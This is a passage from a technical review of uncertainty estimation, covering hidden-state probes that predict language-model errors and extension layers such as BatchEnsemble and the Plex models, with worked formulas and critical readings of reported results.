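Storing the features of the whole pretraining set would be impractical for most users, so the researchers grouped them into 64 clusters and kept only the centres and average distances. One of their feature scores divides the distance from a new vector $e$ to its nearest centre $\mu_c$ by the average distance $\bar{d}_c$ within that cluster:

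$$U(x) = \frac{\|e - \mu_c\|}{\bar{d}_c}$$

A score of 2 means the image lies twice as far from the centre as a typical member of the cluster. Another score compares the nearest centre with all the others. A decision tree, at most three questions deep, combines the signals to accept or reject each map, and a user can see which signal caused a rejection.

Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues counted a map as a failure if its F1 score, which measures how well the predicted area overlaps the true one, was below 0.6 (0.5 for landslides). The table shows how many of the accepted maps were failures when the system accepted half or three-quarters of all maps, and compares this with the result for the single signal that did best in each case.

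| Task | Failures among all maps | Keeping 50%: SHRUG-FM | Keeping 50%: best single signal | Keeping 75%: SHRUG-FM | Keeping 75%: best single signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burned land | 33% | 9.0% | 13.7% | 22.3% | 20.3% |
| Floods | 21% | 10.7% | 10.8% | 14.9% | 13.9% |
| Landslides | 53% | 42.5% | 41.2% | 47.1% | 47.1% |

The combination clearly helped in only one case, burned land with half the maps kept. When the system kept three-quarters of the maps, a single signal matched or beat the combination on all three tasks. SHRUG-FM had the lowest average failure rate over all levels of coverage, and the researchers base their claim of a consistent improvement on that average. However, it includes levels at which the system would reject most of its maps. The landslide figures are also very uncertain, because the test set had only 68 images.

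Most of the useful information came from the ensemble. Disagreement between its networks was the best single signal, or tied for best, in five of the six comparisons. Removing the ensemble's signals from the flood detector lowered its AUROC for predicting failures from 0.73 to 0.52. When half the flood maps were kept, neither feature score alone did better than random rejection, with failure rates of 21% and 23%. The feature scores were more useful for burned land, where the better one reduced the failure rate from 33% to 18%. Removing the facts about the terrain raised the burned-land detector's AUROC from 0.79 to 0.84, probably because the tree had few examples to show which facts mattered.

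The clusters are still practical for other pretrained models. A developer could publish a few dozen centres and average distances with the weights, and users could then measure how far an input lies from the pretraining data without access to that data.

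## Training a probe to predict the model's errors

A probe trained on answers labeled right or wrong can learn what the model's mistakes have in common. A detector that compares features with a sample of normal inputs has no examples of mistakes to learn from.

### The procedure

Suppose an open language model answers questions about dogs, and the builder wants a warning when an answer is likely to be wrong.

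1. Collect questions like those the system will receive. They should cover several topics, such as breeds, feeding, training and diseases.
2. Generate an answer to each question, using the prompt and settings that the finished system will use.
3. Label each answer right or wrong. The probe will learn the habits of the labelling rule, so if the rule marks long answers wrong, the probe will flag long answers.
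4. Store the hidden states for each question and answer.
5. Choose a layer and a token. The usual way is to fit a probe at several positions and keep the one that does best on validation questions, which stay out of both the training and the final test. The choice also affects how well the probe copes with unfamiliar data.
6. Fit the classifier.
7. Test it on whole topics that were absent from its training. If questions about feeding appear in both sets, the probe can score well just by learning that the model is bad at feeding.
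8. Calibrate the output on further labelled answers.

The simplest probe is logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the hidden state $h$ by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total $z$ into a probability that the answer is wrong:

$$z = w \cdot h + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Training finds the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that minimise a loss over $N$ answers, where $y_i$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one:

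$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - p_i)\right] + \lambda \|w\|^2$$

A wrong answer adds 0.11 to the sum if the probe gave it a 90% chance of being wrong, and 2.30 if the probe gave it 10%. The last term keeps the weights small. Without it, a probe with more weights than training answers can usually fit even random labels perfectly.

A probe that reads a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, a common size in models with about seven billion weights, has 4,097 parameters. One prediction takes about 8,000 additions and multiplications. The model itself needs roughly two operations per weight for every token, or 14 billion, so the probe adds less than a millionth to the computation for one token. Storing the hidden states from all 32 layers at one token in each of 10,000 answers takes only 2.6 GB at 16 bits per number.

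Most of the work is in generating and labelling the answers, but collecting hidden states can also be awkward. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) built probes for 18 language models. The fast software that generated the text returned only the last layer's hidden states, so they had to run the finished text through slower software to get the rest.

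### Does the model know the answer?

An early version of this method predicted errors before the model began its answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). If 20 were right, for example, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They then added a small output unit at the last token of the question and trained it to predict the label.

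They fine-tuned the whole model along with this unit instead of training a probe on a frozen model, so a builder would have to run the fine-tuned copy alongside the original. The table gives the unit's AUROC on a model with 52 billion weights, after training on trivia alone and after training on trivia plus arithmetic, word prediction and programming.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia | Trained on four kinds of task |
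|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Predicting a missing word | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Programming | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School mathematics | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Neither training set contained school mathematics, so the improvement on it shows that variety in the training data helps with new tasks. The predictor's estimates also depended on information in the prompt. For an obscure question about a rodeo hall of fame, the estimate rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers put the relevant Wikipedia article before the question.

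The labels record how often the model succeeds, and a model can succeed without knowing the answer. In an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans, a model asked to name a composite number up to 100 would be right about three times in four if it picked a number in that range at random.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, left the model frozen. Their classifier, SAPLMA, is a small neural network with about 1.09 million parameters that uses the hidden state at a statement's last token to predict whether the statement is true. They assembled 6,084 true and false statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and science, and tested the classifier on each topic after training it on the other five.

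With Llama 2 7B, the middle layer gave the highest average accuracy, 83%, compared with 71% for the last layer. Accuracy ranged by topic from 92% on cities to 69% on chemical elements. The same kind of network reached only 54% when it used sentence representations from BERT, a much smaller language model, so the wording of the statements gave little indication of whether they were true.

SAPLMA did worse on sentences that a model had written itself. On 245 sentences from OPT-6.7B, an older model, its best layer was right 64% of the time. The ranking was better than that suggests, with an AUROC of 0.76, but the classifier called about 70% of the sentences true when fewer than half were. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.88 brought accuracy to 71%. Temperature scaling could not have fixed this, because dividing $z$ by a constant never moves a probability across 50%. The builder would need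 a second parameter that shifts every score:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha z + \beta)}}$$

Azaria and Mitchell also asked GPT-4 which of the 245 sentences were true. It labelled 84% correctly, more than the probe on the weaker model did, but it costs far more to run.

### Training without correctness labels

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, avoided the cost of labelling by training a linear probe to predict semantic entropy, which needs no reference answers. For each question, they generated one answer and stored its hidden states. They then computed the semantic entropy of ten further answers. A threshold $\gamma$ divided the entropies $H_i$ into low and high, placed so as to leave the least variation within the two groups:

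$$\gamma^* = \arg\min_\gamma \left[\sum_{H_i < \gamma}(H_i - \bar{H}_{\text{low}})^2 + \sum_{H_i \ge \gamma}(H_i - \bar{H}_{\text{high}})^2\right]$$

For five questions with entropies of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 1.4 and 1.6, the threshold would fall between 0.2 and 1.4. Once trained, the probe needs one hidden state and no extra samples.

Kossen and colleagues tested the method on four question sets and five models. They report that it generalised better to new tasks than probes trained on correctness, but did not match semantic entropy computed from sampled answers. The hidden states held information about semantic entropy even at the last token of the question, before the model began its answer. Their explanation is that semantic entropy is a property of the model, so the model's hidden states should encode it, whereas correctness also depends on facts outside the model.

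However, semantic entropy is low when the model repeats the same error every time, so a probe trained to predict it learns to classify such errors as safe. A probe trained on correctness labels might learn to recognize them.

### Scoring parts of an answer

A generated biography may contain thirty claims, two of them invented, and a single score for the whole text doesn't show which two. *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (Shelmanov et al., 2025) introduces uncertainty heads, small modules that use the attention weights from each layer of a frozen model, together with statistics about the token probabilities, to estimate whether each factual claim is invented.

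*Gaokerena* (2026), which adapts the method to a family of Persian medical models, labels every token in an invented claim 1 and every token in a supported claim 0. The loss ignores all other tokens, such as headings and punctuation, so the head learns only from text that can be true or false.

Shelmanov and colleagues report that the heads detected invented claims better than earlier methods did, on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of prompt. They also released trained heads for Llama, Gemma 2 and Mistral models, which people can use without labelling any data.

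Token-level probes score each token as the model produces it. Obeso and colleagues introduced linear probes for this in 2025, according to *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025). Liang and Wang compared a linear probe with a small neural network. Claude 4 Sonnet labelled their training text, using web search to check every name, date, place, organisation and citation.

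With a threshold that falsely flagged 10% of the sound material, the linear probe caught 69% of the hallucinations and the neural network 70%. Token entropy caught 11%, about what a random score would catch. The neural network's advantage is slight on this measure, though Liang and Wang describe it as significant. Their AUROC figures show a larger gap (0.90 against 0.95), but they match the accuracy figures to four decimal places, which suggests a mistake in one of the columns.

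Uncertainty heads and token-level probes both depend on internal signals that differ from the model's text. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad et al., 2025) found such a difference directly. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song et al., 2026) summarises the result: the hidden states contain signs of an error even while the model is stating the wrong answer. Like the stone counts on the Go boards, this information is inside the model but missing from its output.

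### Wrong tool calls

Language models increasingly act by calling tools, which are outside programs such as a calendar or a booking system. A call can run without raising an error and still be wrong, for example if it books a kennel for the 14th instead of the 15th. The mistake may not show up in ordinary logs because the date is valid.

Yeats and colleagues gave 750 requests to each of their 18 models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion weights, and used an automatic checker to label the tool calls. The error types included wrong values, missing or invented parameters, invented tools, badly formed calls and unnecessary calls. After excluding models that got 20% or more of the calls wrong, they fitted a logistic regression at every fifth layer, on the last token of the call.

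Probes on most of the remaining models had an AUROC above 0.80 at most layers. They worked best in the middle and later layers, and their AUROC was about 0.06 higher on the 70-billion-parameter models than on those with around eight billion. The larger models' accuracy doesn't seem to explain the difference, since accuracy and AUROC were almost unrelated among the nine smaller models.

The researchers also trained probes on some types of error and tested them on others. Many of the AUROCs stayed above 0.75, which is encouraging because nobody can list every type of error in advance.

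The figures for single models are rough. A test set held 225 calls, so a model that was right 85% of the time made about 34 errors. With so few errors, an AUROC of 0.80 would have a standard error of about 0.05. The main results also lack a comparison with token probabilities, which would take fewer resources to use.

### Reasoning that goes wrong

A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before a wrong answer, and the right response depends on how it failed. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, examined wrong attempts at hard mathematics problems by two Qwen3 models, with four and eight billion weights. They cut each attempt at many points and had the model continue from each cut, usually eight or sixteen times. The share of continuations that reached the right answer, $V_t$, estimates whether the attempt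 could still succeed from point $t$. They counted an attempt as lost at $t$ if this share was at most 10% there and at every later cut:

$$\max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'} \le 0.1$$

This rule sorts the failures into three types. The probe was trained on whether final answers were right. It missed an error if it gave the attempt at least a 50% chance of being right. The last column shows the results for the larger model.

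| Type of failure | Illustrative shares at four cuts | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Lost from the start | 0.05, 0, 0, 0 | About 80% |
| Lost partway, after one bad step | 0.6, 0.5, 0.05, 0 | 81% |
| Never lost, but wrong in the end | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 | 47% |

The probe was therefore best at catching errors that a second attempt might well have fixed. It missed most of the errors that need a person or a better model to fix, including the most common type, attempts that were bound to fail from the start. A stricter cutoff would catch more of these errors but also raise more false alarms. Most attempts were right, so even a well-calibrated probe gives most attempts more than a 50% chance of being right.

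Differences in problem difficulty or attempt length could explain part of the gap. After Subhnil and colleagues adjusted for length, difficulty, the position of the answer and the initial chance of success, the miss rate was still 12.5 points higher for attempts lost partway than for those never lost. In the smaller model, the difference was 3.7 points.

A second probe, trained on the continuation shares, ranked the same two types in the opposite order. The hidden states therefore contain enough information for either ranking, and the training design determines which one the probe produces.

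Finding the bad step was harder. A rule that always picked the point a fixed fraction of the way through an attempt did at least as well as every individual probe tested. On the smaller model, a probe trained to find the step did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. The labels may partly explain this, because eight or sixteen continuations give only a rough estimate of where an attempt went wrong.

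### Vision-language models

Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tested three open models with three to seven billion weights. One benchmark, POPE, asks whether a particular object is in a picture. The researchers chose each probe's layer on validation questions and tested it once on separate ones. The AUROCs on POPE were:

| Score | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
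|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Probe at the best layer | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The 0.97 for Qwen2-VL is less certain than it looks because the test set included only about 25 errors. The model answered 87% of the questions correctly, and 200 of the 1,000 questions were used for testing.

On yes-or-no questions, the probe could also use the model's answer as a shortcut to predicting errors. If half of the pictures lack the object and the model's only mistake is to say "yes" to 40% of those, a score based only on whether the model said "yes" would have an AUROC of 0.69. That is well below 0.97, but it would be a fairer baseline than 0.5.

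Across four benchmarks, the probe beat the answer's probability in seven of 12 comparisons. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026), a closely related study, gives details for two of the benchmarks, VQAv2 (general questions about pictures) and TextVQA (questions about text in pictures). The probe did better on both with LLaVA, and the answer's probability did better on both with PaliGemma. With Qwen2-VL, the probe did better on TextVQA and the answer's probability did better on VQAv2.

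Mann and colleagues also found that the correlation between correctness and the concentration of a model's attention on one part of the picture was almost exactly zero, although concentrated attention is commonly assumed to indicate reliability. This doesn't contradict Alzahrani and colleagues, who found that attention to the counted parts was higher before correct answers, because attention can be sharply focused on the wrong place. A classifier trained on attention features from all 32 layers of LLaVA reached 0.73, so attention does contain some information about errors, which the uncertainty heads depend on.

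A different design targets answers that come from prior knowledge rather than from the picture. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) trains its probe on correctness labels and on the contrast between the model's hidden states for the real picture and for a blank one. If the two states hardly differ, the picture probably had little effect on the answer. This might catch a model that answers with the usual number of legs for a parrot without counting the legs in the picture.

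### When a simple score does as well

A probe's AUROC means little unless it is compared with a simpler baseline on the same answers. On hard mathematics, Subhnil and colleagues compared their probe with a classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as the number of sentences and how often the model backtracked. They had decided in advance that the probe should beat the classifier's AUROC by at least 0.05, and it missed that margin at both model sizes. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) made a similar comparison for models that write code.

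| Task | Model | Probe | Rival score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in pictures | LLaVA-1.5 | 0.96 | 0.54 (answer probability) |
| General picture questions | PaliGemma | 0.80 | 0.89 (answer probability) |
| Text in pictures | PaliGemma | 0.81 | 0.86 (answer probability) |
| Hard mathematics | Qwen3-8B | 0.81 | 0.77 (text features) |
| Programming | DiffuCoder-7B | 0.84 | 0.84 (token entropy) |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.68 | 0.70 (sequence probability) |

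The only large gain from a probe came where the answer's probability barely predicted errors. A builder should therefore measure the simple scores first, and train a probe if they do badly. A builder can also combine the probe with simpler features. On the mathematics problems, adding the probe's output to the text features improved the AUROC, so the two did not contain exactly the same information.

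Probes can also help a system choose among several answers. *You Only Think Once* (2026) built a probe for this purpose. On vision-language models, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.86 and was higher for larger models.

### What the probe has learned

A successful probe shows only that the hidden states contain information correlated with errors. That information could be about the topic, the difficulty of the question or the length of the answer. The titles of the early papers suggest the stronger conclusion that a model knows when it is wrong.

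A small calculation shows how much such information can achieve. Suppose the dog assistant answers 100 questions about breeds, with 90 right, and 100 about diseases, with 50 right. A probe that only recognises the topic would give all the breed questions the same low risk and all the disease questions the same high one. Its AUROC would be

$$\frac{90}{140}\cdot\frac{50}{60} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{90}{140}\cdot\frac{10}{60} + \frac{50}{140}\cdot\frac{50}{60}\right) = 0.74$$

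The first term counts pairs of a correct answer about breeds and a wrong answer about diseases, and the second counts ties. The AUROC within either topic would be 0.5, so the probe would be useless to someone who asks only about diseases.

Holding out whole topics, as Azaria and Mitchell did, prevents a probe from learning which topics the model is bad at. They also trained their classifier on shuffled labels as a control. It fitted 86% of the real training labels but only 63% of the shuffled ones, and they concluded that it lacked the capacity to memorise the data. But a network with a million parameters could probably memorise about 5,000 labels with enough training, and they stopped after five passes. The control does show that the real labels follow a pattern in the hidden states, but it doesn't identify the pattern.

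A probe's output may depend on how a statement is worded. *Truth is Universal* (2024) gives evidence that a classifier trained only on affirmative statements fails on negated ones such as "Paris is not in Italy". Training on both kinds fixed this, even for new topics. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested probes like SAPLMA on altered versions of the statements and concludes that the truth signal depends on superficial resemblance.

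Choo and colleagues show how to test whether a probe relies on particular words. Their probes predict what a request requires, such as a web search or a calculation, rather than whether an answer is wrong, but the same test design applies to probes that predict errors. They wrote 220 requests with misleading cues. One mentions a report called "Current Stock", which suggests a need for live data, but the request already contains the number the user wants. The probes beat the best classifier based on words or sentence representations by 20 to 24 percentage points. For the dog assistant, an equivalent test would use questions that look difficult but the model answers correctly, such as easy questions about breeds with unusual names.

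*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) combines several controls in studying whether a model will accept or change its answer when checking it.

- A classifier trained on 202 surface features of the text predicted the outcomes only a little better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.59.
- A probe on the third token of the question served as a comparison for probes placed after the answer. At that point the model has processed almost none of the question, so any success there can't come from the answer.
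- The researchers sampled 20 answers to each question to measure how often the model got it right, and included that rate in their statistical analysis. They could then check whether the hidden state added anything to it.

Question difficulty is the hardest explanation of a probe's success to rule out, because a hard question may look hard in any topic. The best control compares a right and a wrong answer to the same question, so that differences between questions, such as topic and difficulty, cannot explain the result. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) made this comparison using hidden states from early in the model's reasoning. The hidden states added little to predictions across different questions once the baseline included length, token confidence and difficulty, but they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question.

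A score computed before the answer can't pass this test. The predictor that Kadavath and colleagues built, for example, gives each question one number, so it can't distinguish right answers to that question from wrong ones. Yeats and colleagues take the transfer between error types in the tool-call results as a sign that the probes learned a general notion of correctness. But if difficult requests cause every type of error, a probe that detected difficulty would transfer just as well. Comparing right and wrong calls for the same request would help to show whether the probes detect correctness or difficulty.

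A warning based on difficulty can still be useful, since models make more errors on hard questions. But the builder should know that the probe is measuring difficulty, because a score that takes less compute may measure it equally well, and because the probe will miss the model's errors on easy questions.

A probe's success does not show that the model uses the information the probe reads. Pang and colleagues tested whether the model does on Go boards by masking stones and watching the answer change. Mann and colleagues switched off the five units of LLaVA's hidden state that their probe relied on most. Accuracy fell from 54.5% to 52.5%, a difference of four answers out of 200, while switching off five random units had no effect. In PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, switching off the ten most important units changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

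Strengthening the signal might improve a model's answers if the model could act on it. Yuan and colleagues tried this in 2026 by pushing the hidden states of two models along the probe's direction. According to Subhnil and colleagues, accuracy did not rise consistently, and Yuan and colleagues considered the signal useful for diagnosis.

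## Adding layers that express uncertainty

Unlike a probe, which adds a separate score, an extension layer changes the model's own probabilities. If the breed classifier labels a coyote "husky" with a probability of 95%, the layer should lower that to perhaps 60%, so that the top-class probability better indicates when the classifier is unreliable. The layer can also change which breed gets the highest probability, so the builder has to measure the classifier's accuracy again. Many of these layers also require training part or all of the original model, so they can't be added to a frozen one.

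### BatchEnsemble: several members sharing their weights

To build a deep ensemble, a developer trains several copies of a network from different random starting points and averages their probabilities. The copies mostly agree on familiar inputs but often disagree on unfamiliar ones, and this disagreement lowers the confidence of the averaged prediction. Three copies need three times the memory and computation of one, which few people have available for a large model.

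BatchEnsemble, which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2020, is a cheaper approximation. In each layer, the members share one weight matrix $W_0$, and each member $i$ adds two vectors of its own, $r_i$ and $s_i$:

$$W_i = W_0 \circ (r_i s_i^\top)$$

The symbol $\circ$ means multiplying entry by entry, so the shared weight in row $a$ and column $b$ is multiplied by the $a$-th number in $r_i$ and the $b$-th number in $s_i$. The grid of multipliers has rank one, meaning that two vectors determine all of it. For an input $x$, entry $a$ of the member's output is

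$$(W_i x)_a = \sum_b W_{0,ab}\, r_{i,a}\, s_{i,b}\, x_b = r_{i,a} \sum_b W_{0,ab}\,(s_{i,b}\, x_b)$$

Moving the row factor $r_i$ outside the sum gives $W_i x = r_i \circ (W_0 (s_i \circ x))$. The computer therefore scales the input by $s_i$, applies the shared matrix $W_0$ and scales the result by $r_i$, without storing $W_i$.

A layer with an $m \times n$ matrix and $M$ members needs $mn + M(m+n)$ parameters, compared with $Mmn$ for separate networks. In a layer that turns 1,024 numbers into 4,096, the shared matrix has 4,194,304 weights. Three members add 15,360, or 0.4%, whereas three separate matrices would have 12.6 million in total. But because the members differ only in how they scale the shared matrix's rows and columns, their predictions can't vary as freely as those of separately trained networks.

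Tran and colleagues used BatchEnsemble in Plex, mostly in the last two transformer blocks, so that the ensemble members shared all the earlier computation. They trained the whole model, including the shared weights and the new vectors.

### A last layer whose uncertainty grows with distance

An ordinary last layer can be very confident about an input unlike anything in the training data, because its logits can keep growing as the hidden state moves away from the boundary between two classes. A Gaussian process is a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. An exact one compares each new input with every training example, which is too slow for large datasets. Liu and colleagues proposed a faster version in 2020, which replaces the comparisons with random features:

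$$\phi(x) = \cos(W h(x) + b), \qquad \text{logit}(x) = \phi(x)^\top \beta$$

Here $h(x)$ is the last hidden state. The entries of $W$ and $b$ are random and fixed, and training sets only the weights $\beta$. With many suitably scaled features, the product $\phi(x)^\top \phi(x')$ is close to 1 when two hidden states are very close, and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

The layer also computes a variance for the logits:

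$$v(x) = \phi(x)^\top (I + \Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} \phi(x)$$

The matrix $\Phi$ holds the random features of all the training examples. Suppose there are only two features, and all 99 training photographs have the values (1, 0). The matrix in brackets then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A new photograph at (1, 0) gets a variance of 1/100, and one at (0, 1), where there were no training photographs, gets a variance of 1.

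The layer turns this into probabilities by averaging the softmax output over logits with that variance. A standard approximation divides every logit by $\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}$, where $v$ is the variance. With logits of 5, 3 and 1, the top-class probability is 0.87 at a variance of 0.01 and 0.82 at a variance of 1. This drop is modest, and its size depends on how the builder scales the variance.

The layer measures distance between hidden states, so it has the same weakness as the feature-based detectors. In the small network whose features for dogs overlapped those for cats, a Gaussian process would have been just as confident about the dogs. Liu and colleagues' original method also constrained the hidden layers to keep different inputs apart. Tran and colleagues left out this constraint because, they argue, a pretrained model's hidden states already reflect differences in meaning. They fine-tuned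 the model beneath the new layer, but the layer needs only hidden states, so a builder could fit it to a frozen model.

### A last layer for ambiguous labels

Heteroscedastic layers, which take their name from the statistical term for noise that varies from input to input, are designed for ambiguous cases like the dog photographed in fog. Collier and colleagues' version computes both a mean and a covariance matrix for the logits from the hidden state:

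$$z \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu(x), \Sigma(x)), \qquad p(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\text{softmax}(z/\tau)\right]$$

For the foggy photograph, the layer can make the husky and malamute logits vary in opposite directions. Some draws then give husky the higher probability, and others malamute. Their average splits most of the probability between the two breeds and gives almost none to beagle. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharp the probabilities are.

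With 1,000 classes, $\Sigma(x)$ would have a million entries for every image. A low-rank approximation, $\Sigma(x) \approx V(x)V(x)^\top$, needs only 10,000 numbers if $V$ has ten columns. The builder has to tune the rank and the temperature. Like the Gaussian-process layer, this layer could be added to a frozen model, but Plex fine-tuned the model with it. The layer targets aleatoric uncertainty, whereas the Gaussian process and BatchEnsemble target epistemic uncertainty.

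### What the Plex study found

Tran and colleagues combined these parts in 2022 in two sets of models, ViT-Plex for images and T5-Plex for text. ViT-Plex added BatchEnsemble and a heteroscedastic layer to vision transformers with 22, 87 and 325 million parameters. T5-Plex added BatchEnsemble and a Gaussian-process layer to Google's T5 language models with up to 880 million parameters. The researchers pretrained the largest vision models on JFT, Google's collection of web images, and started the language models from the published T5 weights.

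They then fine-tuned each model on a task and tested it across the ten types of task and 40 datasets. The two combinations had the best average ranks among the methods with manageable compute requirements, over 139 measurements for vision and 54 for language. Because the researchers fine-tuned the models' weights, Plex is not an add-on to a frozen model, and its results provide little evidence of how the same layers would perform if they were the only part trained.

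On familiar images, the extensions cut expected calibration error roughly in half, but the error was already below 2.5% on average, so the practical gain would be small. On shifted images, the error improved by about 3%, presumably in percentage points, with a similar improvement for text. This gain is more useful because overconfidence is usually worse on unfamiliar data.

The results for detecting new classes are less impressive. The table gives the AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images, for the largest vision model and three scores.

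| Model | Top-class probability | Entropy | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extension | 0.929 | 0.944 | 0.982 |
| Gaussian process, at fine-tuning | 0.927 | 0.940 | 0.975 |
| Heteroscedastic layer, at fine-tuning | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.985 |
| BatchEnsemble, at fine-tuning | 0.924 | 0.939 | 0.980 |
| BatchEnsemble, in pretraining and fine-tuning | 0.940 | 0.954 | 0.985 |
| Plex | 0.954 | 0.969 | 0.984 |
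| Deep ensemble | 0.946 | 0.961 | 0.987 |

Plex raised the AUROC of the top-class probability from 0.929 to 0.954, and the heteroscedastic layer alone provided most of that gain. This is surprising because that layer is designed for ambiguous labels, while the Gaussian process, which is supposed to respond to unfamiliar inputs, did not help. The choice of score mattered more than any of the extensions. Switching from the top-class probability to the Mahalanobis distance raised the unextended model's AUROC to 0.982, and Plex added only 0.002 with that score.

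In distinguishing ImageNet images from Places images, Plex raised the AUROC of the top-class probability only from 0.828 to 0.831. Overlap between the two datasets limits any detector, but the unextended model still reached 0.880 with the maximum logit. For Plex and most of the other ensemble and heteroscedastic models, the reported maximum-logit figures are identical to the top-class figures. This would happen if the software had stored log-probabilities instead of logits, so the comparison doesn't show whether the extensions improve detection with the maximum logit.

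Models with the heteroscedastic layer also matched the disagreement among human raters of ImageNet images, as the layer was designed to do, better than the unextended model did. Plex was the best single model on this test but did worse on a similar one with CIFAR-10 images.

In one text test, a chatbot's language model had to recognise requests that fit none of its categories. When the requests came from a familiar domain such as banking, the AUROC was 0.877 without extensions, 0.909 with BatchEnsemble and 0.890 with BatchEnsemble plus a Gaussian process, so adding the Gaussian process removed part of BatchEnsemble's gain. Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units and averages several runs, reached 0.917. Among the methods that need relatively little computation, it was also the best at detecting toxic comments, a task with very uneven classes.

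### Mixed results on retina scans

Medical images were a harder test for the extensions, because retina scans look nothing like the web photographs used in pretraining. Tran and colleagues trained the models to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from scans of patients in the United States, then tested them on further American scans and on scans from India taken with different equipment. The comparison includes an ensemble of ResNet-50 networks with no pretraining. The last two rows give the AUROC on the scans that remain after the system rejects those with the least certain diagnoses, averaged over rejection rates.

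| Measure | ResNet-50 ensemble | Pretrained model, no extension | Plex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, United States | 91.6% | 88.7% | 90.0% |
| Accuracy, India | 87.6% | 85.5% | 88.8% |
| AUROC with rejection, United States | 95.0% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| AUROC with rejection, India | 77.9% | 79.5% | 84.8% |

Plex did best on the Indian scans, where a warning signal is most needed. On the American scans, it was less accurate than the ensemble without pretraining and had a lower AUROC with rejection than the model without extensions. The large gain in the last row also depended on pretraining with JFT. When pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a smaller dataset, Plex reached only 78.9%, compared with 78.3% without extensions.

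A separate comparison, with models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, measured accuracy as the system rejected more scans. It covered the two countries and a second pair of tests, in which models trained only on milder cases of the disease were tested on more severe ones. The heteroscedastic layer alone matched or beat Plex in all four tests, and the Gaussian-process layer alone was worse than no extension in all four. On the Indian scans, accuracy stopped rising steadily as the system rejected more, because past certain rejection rates the models were discarding correct diagnoses while still assigning high confidence to wrong ones.

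A hospital could not have predicted from the average ranks which layer would help on its own scans, so it would have had to test each one.

### When the builder can add the layer

Some extensions can be added to an already pretrained model, while others work better if they are also used in pretraining. On ImageNet, Tran and colleagues found that the Gaussian-process and heteroscedastic layers did about as well when added only at fine-tuning as when used in both stages, but BatchEnsemble did better when used in both. In the CIFAR test above, adding BatchEnsemble only at fine-tuning lowered the AUROC of the top-class probability from 0.929 to 0.924, and using it in both stages raised it to 0.940.

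Few builders can repeat the pretraining of a large model, so last-layer methods are the practical choice for most of them. BatchEnsemble can still be useful to them, since T5-Plex did well on several language tasks with BatchEnsemble added only at fine-tuning.

Tran and colleagues also tried detecting new classes from the features of the pretrained vision model, without fine-tuning it. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the relative Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.934 for the same model's top-class probability after fine-tuning. A frozen model and a reference set therefore provided most of the detection ability, though this model was pretrained with BatchEnsemble.

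### Extensions against size

Each step up in model size in the Plex study took about four times as much computation, roughly the same as running an ensemble of four smaller models, and the larger single model tended to perform better than the ensemble. Size also helped more than the extensions in detecting new classes. With the top-class probability as the score, the 87-million-weight Plex had an AUROC of 0.906 on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, below the 0.929 of the 325-million-weight model with no extension.

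An extension can also help less as the model grows. HANS is a set of sentence pairs designed to cause errors in models that rely on shared words instead of meaning. On these pairs, Plex's extensions raised the selective prediction score of the 250-million-weight T5 from 0.811 to 0.871, but that of the 880-million-weight T5 only from 0.875 to 0.876.

Tran and colleagues found that the training loss on JFT, which measures how well a model fits its pretraining data, predicted most of the reliability scores. Its correlation with the overall score was −0.98, where −1 would be a perfect linear relationship, with the score rising as the loss fell. The comparison covers one research group's models, which differed mainly in size and design, so it does not prove that reducing the loss would make any particular model more reliable.

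The correlation with the uncertainty scores was weaker, at −0.76, and the exceptions were the two measures of calibration, expected calibration error and "calibration AUROC", the paper's term for the AUROC for failure prediction. On CIFAR-10, calibration AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.892 between the middle and largest versions of Plex, perhaps because the few remaining errors were harder to recognise.

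Extensions made more difference to calibration. In the language tests, Plex with 250 million weights was on average better calibrated than the unextended model with 880 million. A larger model is therefore the better choice for someone who wants fewer errors or better recognition of new classes, while an extension is easier to justify when people act on the probabilities themselves.

### Bayesian adapters

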